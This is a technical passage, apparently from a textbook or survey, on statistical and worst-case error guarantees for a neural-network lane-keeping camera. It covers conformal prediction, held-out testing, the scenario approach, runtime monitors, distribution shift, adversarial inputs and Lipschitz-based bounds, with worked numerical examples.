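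A continuous quantity such as the starting offset has infinitely many values, so no calibration drive will have exactly the same offset as a new drive. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) builds on results by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, and considers methods that guarantee 1 − α coverage at each value separately, whatever the distribution of the data. Such a method must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every value that has zero probability of occurring exactly.

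To see why, suppose a method gives a limit of 0.4 m for drives that start exactly 0.1 m from the lane centre. A second world is identical except that errors are enormous for starting offsets in a tiny range around 0.1 m. If one drive in a million starts in this range, the chance that 999 calibration drives include one is only about 0.1%. The method therefore almost always receives the same data in both worlds and must give the same limit. To be right at least 95% of the time in the second world, it must give an enormous limit about 95% of the time in both. The range can be arbitrarily narrow and the errors arbitrarily large, so no finite limit is enough.

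For the lane camera, the limit would be the useless 2.9 m that clipping already guarantees without any data.

According to *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), the same work also shows that the problem remains hard when the coverage requirement is relaxed. However, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* notes that coverage at each state becomes achievable in the limit of infinitely many samples if the distribution of errors changes smoothly with the state.

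A sound bound holds at every allowed state, which is stronger than coverage at each state. The impossibility result does not rule out such a bound, because the bound relies on a model of the camera and the network that excludes the second world.

### Held-out testing and the scenario approach

Calibration-conditional coverage belongs to a family of guarantees with two probabilities, ε and δ. With confidence at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the sample, a new case violates the limit with probability at most ε. Computer scientists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the chance that the sample was misleading, and "approximately" to the permitted violations. Samari and colleagues treat PAC and scenario-based methods as one of three categories of data-driven guarantees.

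#### Testing a limit chosen in advance

In held-out testing, the engineers fix η before they collect the test drives. If more than a share ε of all drives violated the limit, N independent test drives would all stay within it with probability less than

(1 − ε)^N.

If 5% of drives violate the limit, the probability of seeing no violation in N independent drives is 0.95^N, which falls below 0.05 at N = 59. After 59 drives without a violation, the engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of drives violate the limit.

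They can also allow some violations if they decide on the number beforehand. The probability of at most j violations among N drives, when the true rate is ε, is

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to j,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i drives out of N. For 999 drives, this stays below 0.05 up to j = 38. That is exactly the number of calibration drives that the stricter conformal rule leaves above η. A test checks whether at most 38 drives exceed a limit that the engineers have already chosen, while the conformal rule sets the limit so that 38 drives exceed it. The same calculation justifies both.

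*Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) compares conformal prediction with statistical model checking, which applies this kind of test to simulations of a whole system. Statistical model checking treats each run as a pass or a failure and tests whether the probability of passing exceeds a threshold. The user sets the acceptable probabilities of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting this hypothesis, which determine how many runs are needed.

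Qin and colleagues score each run by how far it is from violating the specification, instead of using only the pass or fail result. For the lane car, a drive whose closest distance to the lane margin is 0.3 m would score 0.3 m, and a drive that crosses the margin would have a negative score. They fit a regression model that predicts this score from the simulation's parameters, such as the starting offset, and use conformal prediction to bound the regression error. They label a region of parameters safe if its whole predicted interval is positive, and unsafe if the whole interval is negative. If the interval contains zero, they split the region and repeat.

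They present it as an advantage that their guarantee doesn't depend on the number of samples. With less data, the stated probability stays the same but the interval becomes wider, and it is infinite if there are too few calibration runs. The guarantee is also marginal, so it doesn't include the separate confidence statement that a test provides. A "safe" region may contain some unsafe parameter values, as long as they are rare enough under the user's specified distribution.

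#### Optimising against sampled cases

The scenario approach applies when engineers use the sample to choose a design. They solve an optimisation problem with one constraint for each sampled case, or scenario. For example, if they want the smallest η that no recorded drive's score exceeds, the solution is the largest score.

If the problem is convex (roughly, if any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted) and has d adjustable numbers, then under mild conditions the probability that the chosen design has a violation rate above ε is at most the sum given for held-out testing, with j = d − 1. Each additional adjustable number therefore raises the bound as much as permitting one more violation in a held-out test would.

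For a single limit η, d is 1 and 59 drives are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. If the network tends to place the car too far to the left, separate lower and upper limits on the signed error would be tighter than ±η, but the engineers would then choose two numbers from the data and need 93 drives. A held-out test that allows one violation would also need 93 drives.

This version of the theorem does not apply to the network's own weights, because training a network is not a convex problem. Counting every weight as an adjustable number would also require an enormous sample.

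For a single limit, the scenario approach and conformal prediction can give the same η with different guarantees. If η is the largest score of 59 drives, conformal prediction gives marginal coverage of 59/60, or about 98.3%, while the scenario approach gives coverage of at least 95% with 95% confidence. If η is the largest score of only 19 drives, its marginal coverage is 95%, but the probability that its actual coverage reaches 95% is only about 62%. Anyone who quotes "95%" therefore has to say which probability they mean.

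### Probabilities computed without samples

The type of evidence does not determine the type of claim. A claim can concern every allowed case or only a stated share of cases, and the evidence for it can come from symbolic computation or from samples. All four combinations exist:

| Claim | From symbolic computation | From samples |
|---|---|---|
| Holds in every allowed case | Sound bound on the error | Randomized smoothing, with a small chance that the certificate is false |
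| Holds with a stated probability | Bounds on a network's output distribution | Conformal prediction, held-out testing, scenario approach |

For the two-neuron network from the section on computing sound bounds, the probability of a small error can be computed without sampling. The network's error is −ReLU(x − 1) for x between −1 and 2. If x is equally likely to be anywhere in this range, the error exceeds 0.5 in size only when x is above 1.5, which is a sixth of the range. The error therefore stays within 0.5 with probability exactly 5/6, and this figure has no sampling error.

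*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) does this for larger networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. For a threshold y, the method finds the part of each region where the output is at most y and adds up the probabilities of those parts. The result is exact if the probability density of the inputs is piecewise polynomial. For other densities, the method uses simpler functions that bound the density from above and below. For smooth activation functions, it encloses the network between two ReLU networks. In both cases, the true probability is guaranteed to lie between two computed values, and using finer pieces brings these values as close together as desired.

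The networks in the experiments were small. One had layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons and predicted diabetes progression with noise added to one input. For this network, the average distance between the upper and lower bounds was 0.013, so a probability of 95% would be known to within about one percentage point. In the other tests, which had one to three random inputs, the average distance ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so applying the method directly to camera images looks unrealistic.

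Kofnov and colleagues also estimated the same probabilities from 100 million random samples. On the diabetes network, an average of 7 out of 20 estimates fell outside the guaranteed bounds, partly because the bounds are extremely tight in some places. With so many samples, the typical error of an estimate is at most 0.00005, which would not matter for a claim at the 95% level.

These bounds depend on the assumed distribution of the inputs. If x in the two-neuron example is usually close to 2, the probability of 5/6 is wrong, even though the calculation is correct. Conformal prediction doesn't require a known distribution, because the calibration cases are drawn from it.

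#### Smoothing with and without sampling

Randomized smoothing uses samples to support a claim about every small change to an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier and build a new one from it. The new classifier returns the label that the original gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the most common label. If p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

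σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the new classifier's label. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this certified radius is 0.64.

In practice p is unknown, so the user classifies many noisy copies and computes a lower limit on p at a chosen confidence. Even if 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the user can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993. At that confidence, the user can guarantee a radius of only about 1.23, although the true radius may be larger.

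In *Symbolic Gaussian Smoothing*, Mata, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak (2025) replace the sampling with a single pass that calculates how the mean and covariance of the noise propagate through the network's layers. On two sets of small grayscale images, they report accuracy comparable to the sampled method and certified radii 10% larger on average. They describe the guarantees as exact and non-probabilistic.

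The mean and covariance of the output determine how often each label occurs if the output is Gaussian, but not in general. Gaussian noise generally stops being Gaussian once it passes through a ReLU layer, so a certificate that treats the output as Gaussian contains an approximation error. A larger radius is an improvement only if that error has a known bound.

### Monitors that give many verdicts

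A monitor is a program that checks a system while it runs. For example, a monitor in the lane-keeping car could compare the camera's estimates with an accurate GPS signal to check whether the average error around a given moment is below 0.3 m. In *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) study averages that give less weight to values further before or after that moment. The monitor outputs "inside", "outside" or "inconclusive", and can wait for more measurements before doing so.

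Because individual measurements are noisy, the monitor estimates the expected average and can be wrong. Cano and colleagues allow a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. In their work ε is a distance, not a probability. With ε = 0.05 m, the verdict "inside" counts as wrong only if the expected average is at least 0.35 m. They define three kinds of soundness:

- Pointwise: for one moment and a number of measurements fixed in advance, the verdict is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
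- Local: for one moment, all verdicts about it are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, however many measurements the monitor waits for.
- Uniform: all verdicts about all moments are correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

The difference between pointwise and local soundness matters if the monitor stops measuring as soon as the result looks clear. Each additional check of the data is another chance of a wrong verdict, so pointwise soundness, which holds for one fixed number of measurements, does not cover this case. Local soundness covers the verdict on one image, while uniform soundness covers all the verdicts in a drive. A monitor that gives 30 verdicts per second gives 108,000 in an hour. With δ = 0.05, pointwise soundness permits an average of 5,400 wrong verdicts in that hour, whereas uniform soundness permits one or more wrong verdicts in at most 5% of runs.

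Cano and colleagues establish uniform soundness with a union bound over a run of unlimited length. They assign moment t an error probability of 6δ/(π²(t + 1)²), and these probabilities sum to δ over all moments.

A union bound has a much smaller effect here than in conformal prediction. For pointwise soundness, the margin of error is proportional to √ln(2/δ), so dividing δ = 0.05 among 90 verdicts makes it about 1.5 times as wide. The 90 separate conformal limits needed 1,799 drives instead of 19. The monitor's margin widens so little because the monitor uses a known range for the measurements. Conformal prediction assumes no range, so it needs enough drives to observe the rare large errors.

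The monitor's precision is limited however long it runs, because measurements far from the chosen moment get very little weight. Suppose each step away from that moment reduces a measurement's weight by 1%, and the error can range from 0 to 2.9 m. With δ = 0.05, the pointwise margin never falls below about 0.2 m. If the weight falls by only 0.1% per step, the margin can shrink to 0.06 m, but the average then covers a much longer stretch of road and can hide a short burst of large errors. Cano and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no other method improves on these pointwise margins by more than a constant factor.

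## Exchangeability, distribution shift and feedback

The conformal limit of the previous section, η = 0.4 m with 95% coverage, holds only if a new drive is exchangeable with the 999 calibration drives. Exchangeability fails if road conditions change, the engineers change the controller, or somebody deliberately chooses what the camera sees. In each case the calculation still gives 0.4 m, with no sign that the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

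### More driving at dusk

Suppose that 1% of drives take place at dusk when the engineers calibrate, that the error exceeds η on every dusk drive, and that it exceeds η on 5% of all drives. If p is the failure rate in daylight, then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × p = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0404.

In winter, 30% of drives take place at dusk. The camera, the network and the limit are unchanged, but the failure rate is now

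0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.0404 ≈ 0.328.

Coverage has fallen from 95% to about 67%, although the failure rates in daylight and at dusk have not changed. This is called covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of errors for any given input stays the same.

Calibrating daylight and dusk separately, as in Mondrian conformal prediction, would solve this problem, because coverage within a group doesn't depend on how common the group is. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to predict how safely a vehicle will behave. At a crossing, the vehicle may turn left, turn right or go straight, and each manoeuvre gets its own prediction interval.

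The engineers must know in advance which groups matter. The 999 calibration drives also include only about ten at dusk, fewer than the 19 required for a finite limit, so the engineers would have to record extra dusk drives.

### Weighting the calibration drives

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) keeps all the drives in one calibration set but weights each score by a likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of the drive's conditions in use divided by their frequency during calibration. The ratio is 0.30/0.01 = 30 for dusk and 0.70/0.99 ≈ 0.71 for daylight. The new drive counts as an infinite score with its own weight. The limit η is the smallest score such that the scores above it carry at most 5% of the total weight.

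Suppose that ten of the 999 drives took place at dusk and that they have the ten largest errors. Each dusk drive has weight 30. For a new daylight drive, the total weight is about 1,000, so the scores above η may have a combined weight of at most 50. Only one dusk drive fits within that limit, so η is the second-largest score. For a new dusk drive, the limit is 51, and the infinite score takes up 30 of it. The remaining 21 is too little for another dusk drive, so η is the largest of the 999 scores. Without weights, η was the 50th largest.

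This weighting restores 95% coverage on average, but one or two drives now determine the limit. The effective sample size, commonly estimated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 999 drives to about 105. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this loss makes the actual coverage more variable.

Weaker guarantees under covariate shift matter most to a manufacturer that relies on a single calibration set. Some guarantees for a single set depend on the largest likelihood ratio, so one rare group can weaken them for everyone. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one small group and 0.99 elsewhere. Scaling the guarantee by the largest ratio then has the same effect as making the calibration set about 21 times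 smaller.

Weighting also requires three new assumptions:

- The engineers know the likelihood ratio, as *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) states. Counting dusk drives is easy, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the difficulty of evaluating such ratios in high-dimensional spaces has held back practical use.
- The calibration data include every kind of condition met in use, a requirement that *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally. If no calibration drive took place in snow, there is no snow drive to give more weight to.
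- The errors under given conditions have not changed. A new camera can change the errors at dusk, and no reweighting of old drives corrects for that.

### Guarantees for a whole family of distributions

Robust conformal prediction works even when the new distribution is unknown, provided it lies within a stated distance of the old one. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ρ, coverage falls by at most ρ. For ρ = 0.02, the engineers calibrate at 97% to keep 95% coverage, so they use the 970th smallest score instead of the 950th.

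The change from 1% to 30% dusk drives is a distance of 0.29, so coverage could fall by 29 percentage points. To guarantee 95% coverage after the shift, the engineers would need more than 100% coverage before it, which is impossible. Even a distance of 0.05 is too large for a finite error bound, because the new distribution could put 5% of its drives on arbitrarily large errors. Other distances allow finite bounds under larger shifts, but the user always has to choose a radius, the largest distance the guarantee covers.

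Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, define the family differently. They study simulated robots and want to bound the average reward of a run, which measures how well the robot performs its task, given its starting state. Their family contains every mixture

(1 − c)P + cQ,

where P combines uniform distributions over the regions of starting states that the program has explored, Q is any distribution at all, and c is a fixed share between 0 and 1.

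An imprecise neural network is a set of ordinary networks, here three, that all predict the reward. Their lowest and highest predictions form an interval. A verifier called Sherlock searches for the starting state where this interval is widest, which is where the networks disagree most. The program then simulates 200 runs from nearby states, retrains the networks and repeats the search, 20 times in all.

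The guarantee comes from the way the networks learn. Training penalises the squared distance by which rewards fall outside the interval, plus β times the interval's width. When this penalty is at its minimum, rewards overshoot the upper limit by β/2 on average under the worst distribution in the family, and undershoot the lower limit by the same amount. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches t with probability at most m/t. If the user widens the interval by λβ on each side, then

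P(reward outside the interval) ≤ 2 × (β/2)/(λβ) = 1/λ.

Dutta and colleagues chose λ = 20, which gives 95% coverage. The proof assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family and that training has reached the minimum, but training on a finite number of samples guarantees neither.

They compared the method with plain and robust conformal prediction on ten robots from the MuJoCo simulator, with between 4 and 47 input dimensions. For the shifted test, they drew starting states uniformly from the whole permitted set, whereas the training data also contained extra samples from the explored regions. The table gives the coverage and, in brackets, the interval width for five of the robots, with a radius of 0.02 for the robust method:

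| Robot | Plain conformal | Robust conformal | Imprecise networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 91% (0.033) | 97% (0.036) | 100% (0.085) |
| Swimmer | 92% (0.0028) | 95% (0.0036) | 100% (0.050) |
| Inverted pendulum | 100% (0.0012) | 97% (0.0012) | 100% (0.042) |
| Walker2d | 94% (5.2) | 96% (5.6) | 99% (5.2) |
| Humanoid | 98% (2.7) | 97% (3.0) | 99% (2.8) |

Across all ten robots, the imprecise networks covered 99–100% of test runs, while plain conformal prediction fell below 95% on six. The shift hardly affected plain conformal prediction, whose coverage averaged 94.7% on unshifted data and 94.8% on shifted data, so this comparison is weak evidence about distribution shift.

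Robust conformal prediction with a radius of 0.02 also reached 95% on every robot, and its intervals were narrower on seven of the ten. On the inverted pendulum, the imprecise networks' interval was 35 times as wide as the conformal one. Nearly all of that width is the fixed margin λβ, which adds 0.02 on each side however accurate the networks are. Dutta and colleagues say the main advantage of their method is that the user doesn't need to know the size of the shift beforehand, but the user does have to trust that the family is large enough.

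### Adjusting the limit during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction corrects the limit after each observed error. In a method that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the miscoverage level itself changes from one case to the next:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + s(α − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, and s is a step size. With α = 0.05 and s = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss. Over a long period, the share of misses therefore approaches 5%, however the conditions change.

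This long-run average is a much weaker guarantee than coverage on the next drive. All the misses could occur at dusk. A program that ignored the camera and gave an infinite limit on 19 drives and a limit of zero on the twentieth would also reach 95% coverage. The limit reacts only after a miss, and the car may leave its lane on that drive. After six misses in a row, the level drops from 0.05 to below zero and the limit becomes infinite, so the car would have to stop.

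The method also requires the true error after every case. A test vehicle with an accurate position reference can supply it, but a customer's car usually can't.

### A controller redesigned around its own bound

Suppose the old controller kept the car close to the lane centre. Knowing that η is 0.4 m, the engineers write a new controller that aims for a line 0.4 m from the centre to leave room for cyclists. By the earlier algebra, a car that starts near this line stays within 0.4 m of it, so its offset from the centre never exceeds 0.8 m and it remains in its lane.

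However, the camera now takes pictures from offsets of up to 0.8 m, which rarely occur in the calibration drives, and the network may make larger errors there. The weather, the road and the network have not changed, and the shift comes entirely from how the engineers used the bound. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this endogenous distribution shift.

Scoring each drive by its largest error allows for dependence between errors within a drive, but not for a change of controller, because drives under the old controller are not exchangeable with drives under the new one. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) therefore requires the calibration runs and the future run to come from the same closed-loop process.

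They therefore recorded 500 simulated runs with the controller and safety filter that the vehicle would use, and planned to repeat the calibration until the limit stopped changing. In their example the vehicle's commands cancel out of the estimation error, so a change of controller has no effect on it. With a camera network, a change of controller can affect the error, because the error depends on where the car is.

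Each old drive can also be weighted by the ratio of the whole drive's probabilities under the two controllers. If the controllers are deterministic, this ratio generally doesn't exist, because the new commands never occur in the old drives. If the controllers choose commands at random, the ratios for the individual steps multiply, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 90 steps gives about 5,300 for the drive.

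### Recalibrating after each update

Binny and Dixit tested repeated calibration on simulated vehicles that cross each other's paths. Each vehicle predicts where the others will go and plans a path around them, and the prediction limit determines how much distance it keeps. If one vehicle keeps more distance, the others react, which changes the prediction errors. One version calibrated once with 1,000 runs. Two others calibrated four times with 250 runs each, and one of these also retrained the predictor each time.

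| | Calibrated once | Calibrated four times | Also retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, misses (target at most 15%) | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Two vehicles, successful runs | 90.5% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, misses (target at most 10%) | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Three vehicles, successful runs | 88.5% | 87.5% | 97.0% |

A run succeeds if the vehicle under study reaches its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurs. With two vehicles, the single calibration made that vehicle too cautious, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, it produced four times as many misses as permitted. A shift caused by feedback can therefore make a limit either too large or too small.

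These miss rates are per prediction. The share of runs with at least one miss may be much higher, so the table doesn't confirm a guarantee for whole runs.

The theory behind repeated calibration requires each update to change the limit less than the last one did, so that the limit converges. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the limits began to change again after further rounds, which Binny and Dixit interpret as an unstable fixed point. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes a guarantee of convergence from a guarantee of coverage after each update. Coverage after each update matters because the vehicles have to drive under each intermediate limit to collect the next data.

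#### Adding a margin for the update itself

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee for the intermediate rounds. Their example is a car that passes a pedestrian, who reacts to it. Let q be the limit calibrated under the current controller and r the limit that the car currently uses. The new limit r′ must satisfy

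r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

Here κ combines how strongly the car's commands change with the limit and how strongly the pedestrian's path changes with those commands. If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With r = 2 m, q = 0.5 m and κ = 0.5, the new limit is 1 m. The car can't go straight to a limit of 0.5 m because the pedestrian may behave differently when the car drives closer.

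In the simulation, the pedestrian moves away from the car, and the researchers deliberately used a predictor that does not account for this. Coverage is how often the pedestrian stays within the limit around the predicted path, so a miss is not necessarily a collision. With 1,000 runs per update and a 90% target, the limit shrank to about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target throughout. When the researchers recalibrated without the margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the limit had settled. When they calibrated only once, coverage fell to nearly zero.

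In a second simulation, with quadcopters, no collisions occurred under any method. The other quadcopters had learned during training to avoid collisions, so they hardly changed their behaviour in response to the new controller. This test used κ = 0.6, although the convergence proof requires κ below one third.

The method needs a safe initial limit and a known bound on how strongly the pedestrian can react. A simulator's equations supply that bound, but a real person may stop abruptly because of a tiny change in the car's speed. Each update also has a 5% chance of using misleading calibration data. Over 20 updates these chances add up to 100%, so the analysis does not guarantee that all 20 limits are valid.

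### Errors that depend less on the controller

Engineers can also reduce the shift by calibrating a quantity that the controller barely affects. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, tested this on a simulated linear system with five state variables and random noise. They compared three kinds of set that should contain the system's states over five time steps:

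- Boxes around the average recorded state, widened until they hold enough calibration runs.
- Reachable sets from a model fitted to data, widened in the same way.
- Reachable sets from the same model, widened by a limit on its prediction error. The model receives each run's actual starting state and commands, so this error comes only from noise and from mistakes in the model.

They calibrated each set on 100 runs and tested it on 10,000, with a coverage target of 95%. The results are averages over 20 calibration sets:

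| Test conditions | Boxes | Model sets | Model sets with error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 97.7% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Starts at the corners of the starting set | 73.8% | 62.1% | 99.98% |
| New feedback controller | 83.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Corner starts and extreme commands | 11.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

The sets based on prediction error had about six times the volume of the others, which makes them about 43% wider in each of the five dimensions.

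Their high coverage under a new controller is an experimental result and is not yet guaranteed. A guarantee requires a bound ρ on how much the model's own mistakes can contribute to the score for any permitted start and commands, and 2ρ must be added to the calibrated limit. Huang and colleagues leave estimating ρ from data to future work. The approach is less useful for a camera, because a perception error can depend directly on the car's position, which the controller determines.

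### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Suppose only one image in a million makes the network's error exceed 0.9 m. A randomly chosen drive will rarely contain such an image, but an attacker who can paint marks on the road or interfere with the camera's signal can search for one and present it to every passing car. The conformal limit holds with a probability averaged over random drives, so it doesn't protect against this attack. Choosing a smaller α doesn't help as long as one harmful image remains. A sound bound covers such an image, provided its model includes that image.

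Almost all work on conformal prediction assumes clean test data, according to *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (2023). One way to handle an attacker who can change each image by at most ε is to combine conformal prediction with a network verifier, as in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024). The verifier can be applied at either of two points.

During calibration, the method bounds the largest error that any permitted change to each calibration image could cause. The engineers then sort these bounds, instead of the measured errors, to set the limit. With probability at least 95%, the bound for a new clean image is within this limit, so the error on a version attacked with a permitted change is too.

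Alternatively, the verifier can run while the system operates and compute the range of position estimates for all images within ε of the one received. The clean image is among them, so the range includes the estimate the network would have made without the attack. If the range is 0.1 m to 0.3 m and the ordinary limit is 0.4 m, the true offset lies between −0.3 m and 0.7 m with probability at least 95%. At 30 images per second, the verifier would have only 33 milliseconds for each image.

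*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* reports that both variants restored valid coverage under attack in classification and regression tests. The attacks were limited by the total change over all pixels, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, or the largest change to any one pixel.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker stays within ε and does not choose the underlying scene. An attacker who waits for dusk breaks exchangeability even without altering the image. In a closed loop, the first altered image also changes how the car steers, so the next clean image comes from a position the car might never have reached otherwise. A guarantee for single images therefore doesn't extend to a whole drive under attack.

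*Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* requires the prediction to withstand only most small changes to an input, instead of all of them. This is reasonable for sensor noise, but an attacker can look for the changes that the prediction doesn't withstand.

### What data can and cannot confirm

Data can show that exchangeability has failed, but they cannot prove that it will hold on the next drive. A large failure is easy to detect if the engineers can still measure the true error. Suppose they raise an alarm when at least four of 20 new drives exceed η. If coverage is still 95%, this rule gives a false alarm about 1.6% of the time. If coverage has dropped to 67%, it detects the drop about 93% of the time. Small changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a drop from 95% to 94% with 90% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate takes roughly 4,400 drives.

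Without a position reference, engineers can still check whether the share of dusk drives has changed, but not whether the errors at dusk have. The repairs differ in how far data can test their assumptions:

| Repair | What data can show | What data cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | How common each recorded condition is | Errors in conditions missing from the calibration data |
| Robust conformal prediction | Estimated size of past shifts | Size of the next shift |
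| Online adaptation | Share of misses so far | Whether the next drive will be a miss |
| Margin for each controller update | Strongest reaction observed so far | Strongest reaction possible |
| Verification against altered images | Errors under known attacks | Whether future attackers will stay within ε |

The feedback problem is the easiest of the three to test directly. Engineers can freeze the new controller, record new drives with it and compare the errors with the limit they have already chosen. This is the held-out test from the previous section, for which 59 independent drives without a violation are enough. The engineers have no valid bound for the new controller until they complete those drives, and they need new drives if they change the controller again.

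## From finitely many samples to every state

A held-out test on 59 new drives bounds how often the error exceeds a chosen value, but not how large the error can be at a state that none of the drives visited. A sound worst-case bound has to cover those states too, so deriving one from measurements requires an assumption about how the error behaves between the measured states.

For simplicity, suppose the lane camera's error v depends only on the car's offset x. The engineers place the car at 101 offsets from −1 m to 1 m, spaced 2 cm apart, and measure the error at each. The largest measured error is 0.25 m.

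Without further assumptions, these measurements don't limit the error at any other offset, for much the same reason that no finite limit guarantees coverage at every state. An error function could match every measurement and still have a spike of any height at an offset of 1 cm, halfway between two of them. The only remaining bound is the 2.9 m from clipping. A finer grid doesn't help, because a spike can still fit between neighboring measurements.

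### Limiting the slope

The most common assumption is a Lipschitz constant L for the error:

|v(x) − v(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|.

With L = 15, moving the car by 1 cm changes the error by at most 15 cm. Every offset between −1 m and 1 m lies within 1 cm of a measurement, so

|v| ≤ 0.25 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.40 m.

If two neighbouring measurements are both 0.25 m, the error could rise to 0.40 m halfway between them, so no bound below 0.40 m is valid. If the worst measurement is 0.25 m and its neighbour is only 0.21 m, the error between them can reach at most 0.38 m.

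The safety argument needs only a bound below 0.9 m, so a coarser grid would be enough. With 25 offsets about 8.3 cm apart, the bound is 0.25 + 15 × 0.042 ≈ 0.88 m, provided the largest measured error is still 0.25 m.

The measurements also don't have to cover the whole lane. Suppose they cover only offsets up to 0.4 m on either side, which takes 41 of the 101 points. The next offset is at most the average of the current offset and the error bound, so a car that starts within 0.4 m stays there. If the measurements stop at 0.3 m, the argument fails because the car can reach 0.35 m. That is 5 cm from the nearest measurement, so the error bound there is 0.25 + 15 × 0.05 = 1 m.

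Dean and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The error bound grows as the car moves away from the training data, and larger errors take the car farther away. If the controller is robust enough to errors, the state stays in a region around the data where the bound holds. They recommend using this condition when designing the controller.

### Where the constant comes from

The bound of 0.40 m is only as reliable as the assumption that L = 15. For a camera network, the error is v(x) = nn(p(x)) − x, where p turns the offset x into an image. The slope of v is at most the network's Lipschitz constant times the camera's, plus 1.

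A verifier can compute an upper limit for the network from its weights. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that such limits can take a lot of computation or be overly conservative. The camera needs a separate model. In the earlier pinhole example, moving the car by 2 cm shifted a lane marking by one pixel. Suppose this shift turns 200 pixels from black to white. The Euclidean distance between the two images is then √200 ≈ 14, or about 707 per metre of movement. If the network's estimate can change by 0.1 m per unit of image distance, the combined limit is L ≈ 72, and the bound on the 2 cm grid rises to 0.97 m. Halving the grid spacing reduces the bound to 0.61 m.

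Without a model, the engineers could try to estimate L from the measurements. If the errors at neighbouring measurements differ by at most 6 cm, the steepest measured slope is 0.06/0.02 = 3, which would give a bound of 0.28 m. But if the true L is 15, the error can reach 0.40 m between two measurements.

A slope between two measurements can never exceed the true Lipschitz constant, so this estimate can be too low but never too high, and a low estimate can make the error bound too small. The estimate also misses the steep sides of any spike that falls between measurements. Doubling the estimate raises the bound to 0.31 m, but the data don't show that a factor of two is enough. Liu and colleagues warn that Lipschitz estimates from samples are generally not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

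More data can improve the estimate under additional assumptions. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate both the behaviour of a random system and its Lipschitz constant from n samples. They point out that even some methods for systems with fully unknown dynamics take the constant as given. Their estimation error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(3+d)), where d is the number of state variables, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data for one state variable and 512 times as much for six. The result is asymptotic, meaning that it holds as the data grow without limit, so engineers can't use the rate alone to judge how far to trust an estimate from the samples they have.

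### Six conditions instead of one

A real camera's error also depends on heading, speed, the position of the sun and the state of the road. With six such conditions and 101 values of each, a full grid has 101⁶ ≈ 10¹² points. Recording one image at each point, at 30 images per second, would take about 1,100 years.

This count holds if the engineers measure the distance between two states by the condition that differs most. With Euclidean distance, the centre of a grid cell is √6 times as far from the nearest grid point, so the same grid gives a bound of 0.62 m instead of 0.40 m.

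A looser bound needs far fewer points. For a bound just below 0.9 m, 25 values per condition are enough, which makes about 244 million points, or 94 days of recording. That might be feasible in a simulator, but nobody can place a real car in 244 million prescribed combinations of heading, sunlight and wet road. Samari and colleagues consider such methods mainly suited to simulators, because engineers must restart the system at many chosen states.

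### Turning a scenario solution into a robust one

The same reasoning applies when engineers use the samples to choose a design. In the scenario approach, they find the best design d for the sampled cases, and d will probably violate its constraints in only a small share of unseen cases. Samari and colleagues describe how to rule out these remaining violations with a Lipschitz constant.

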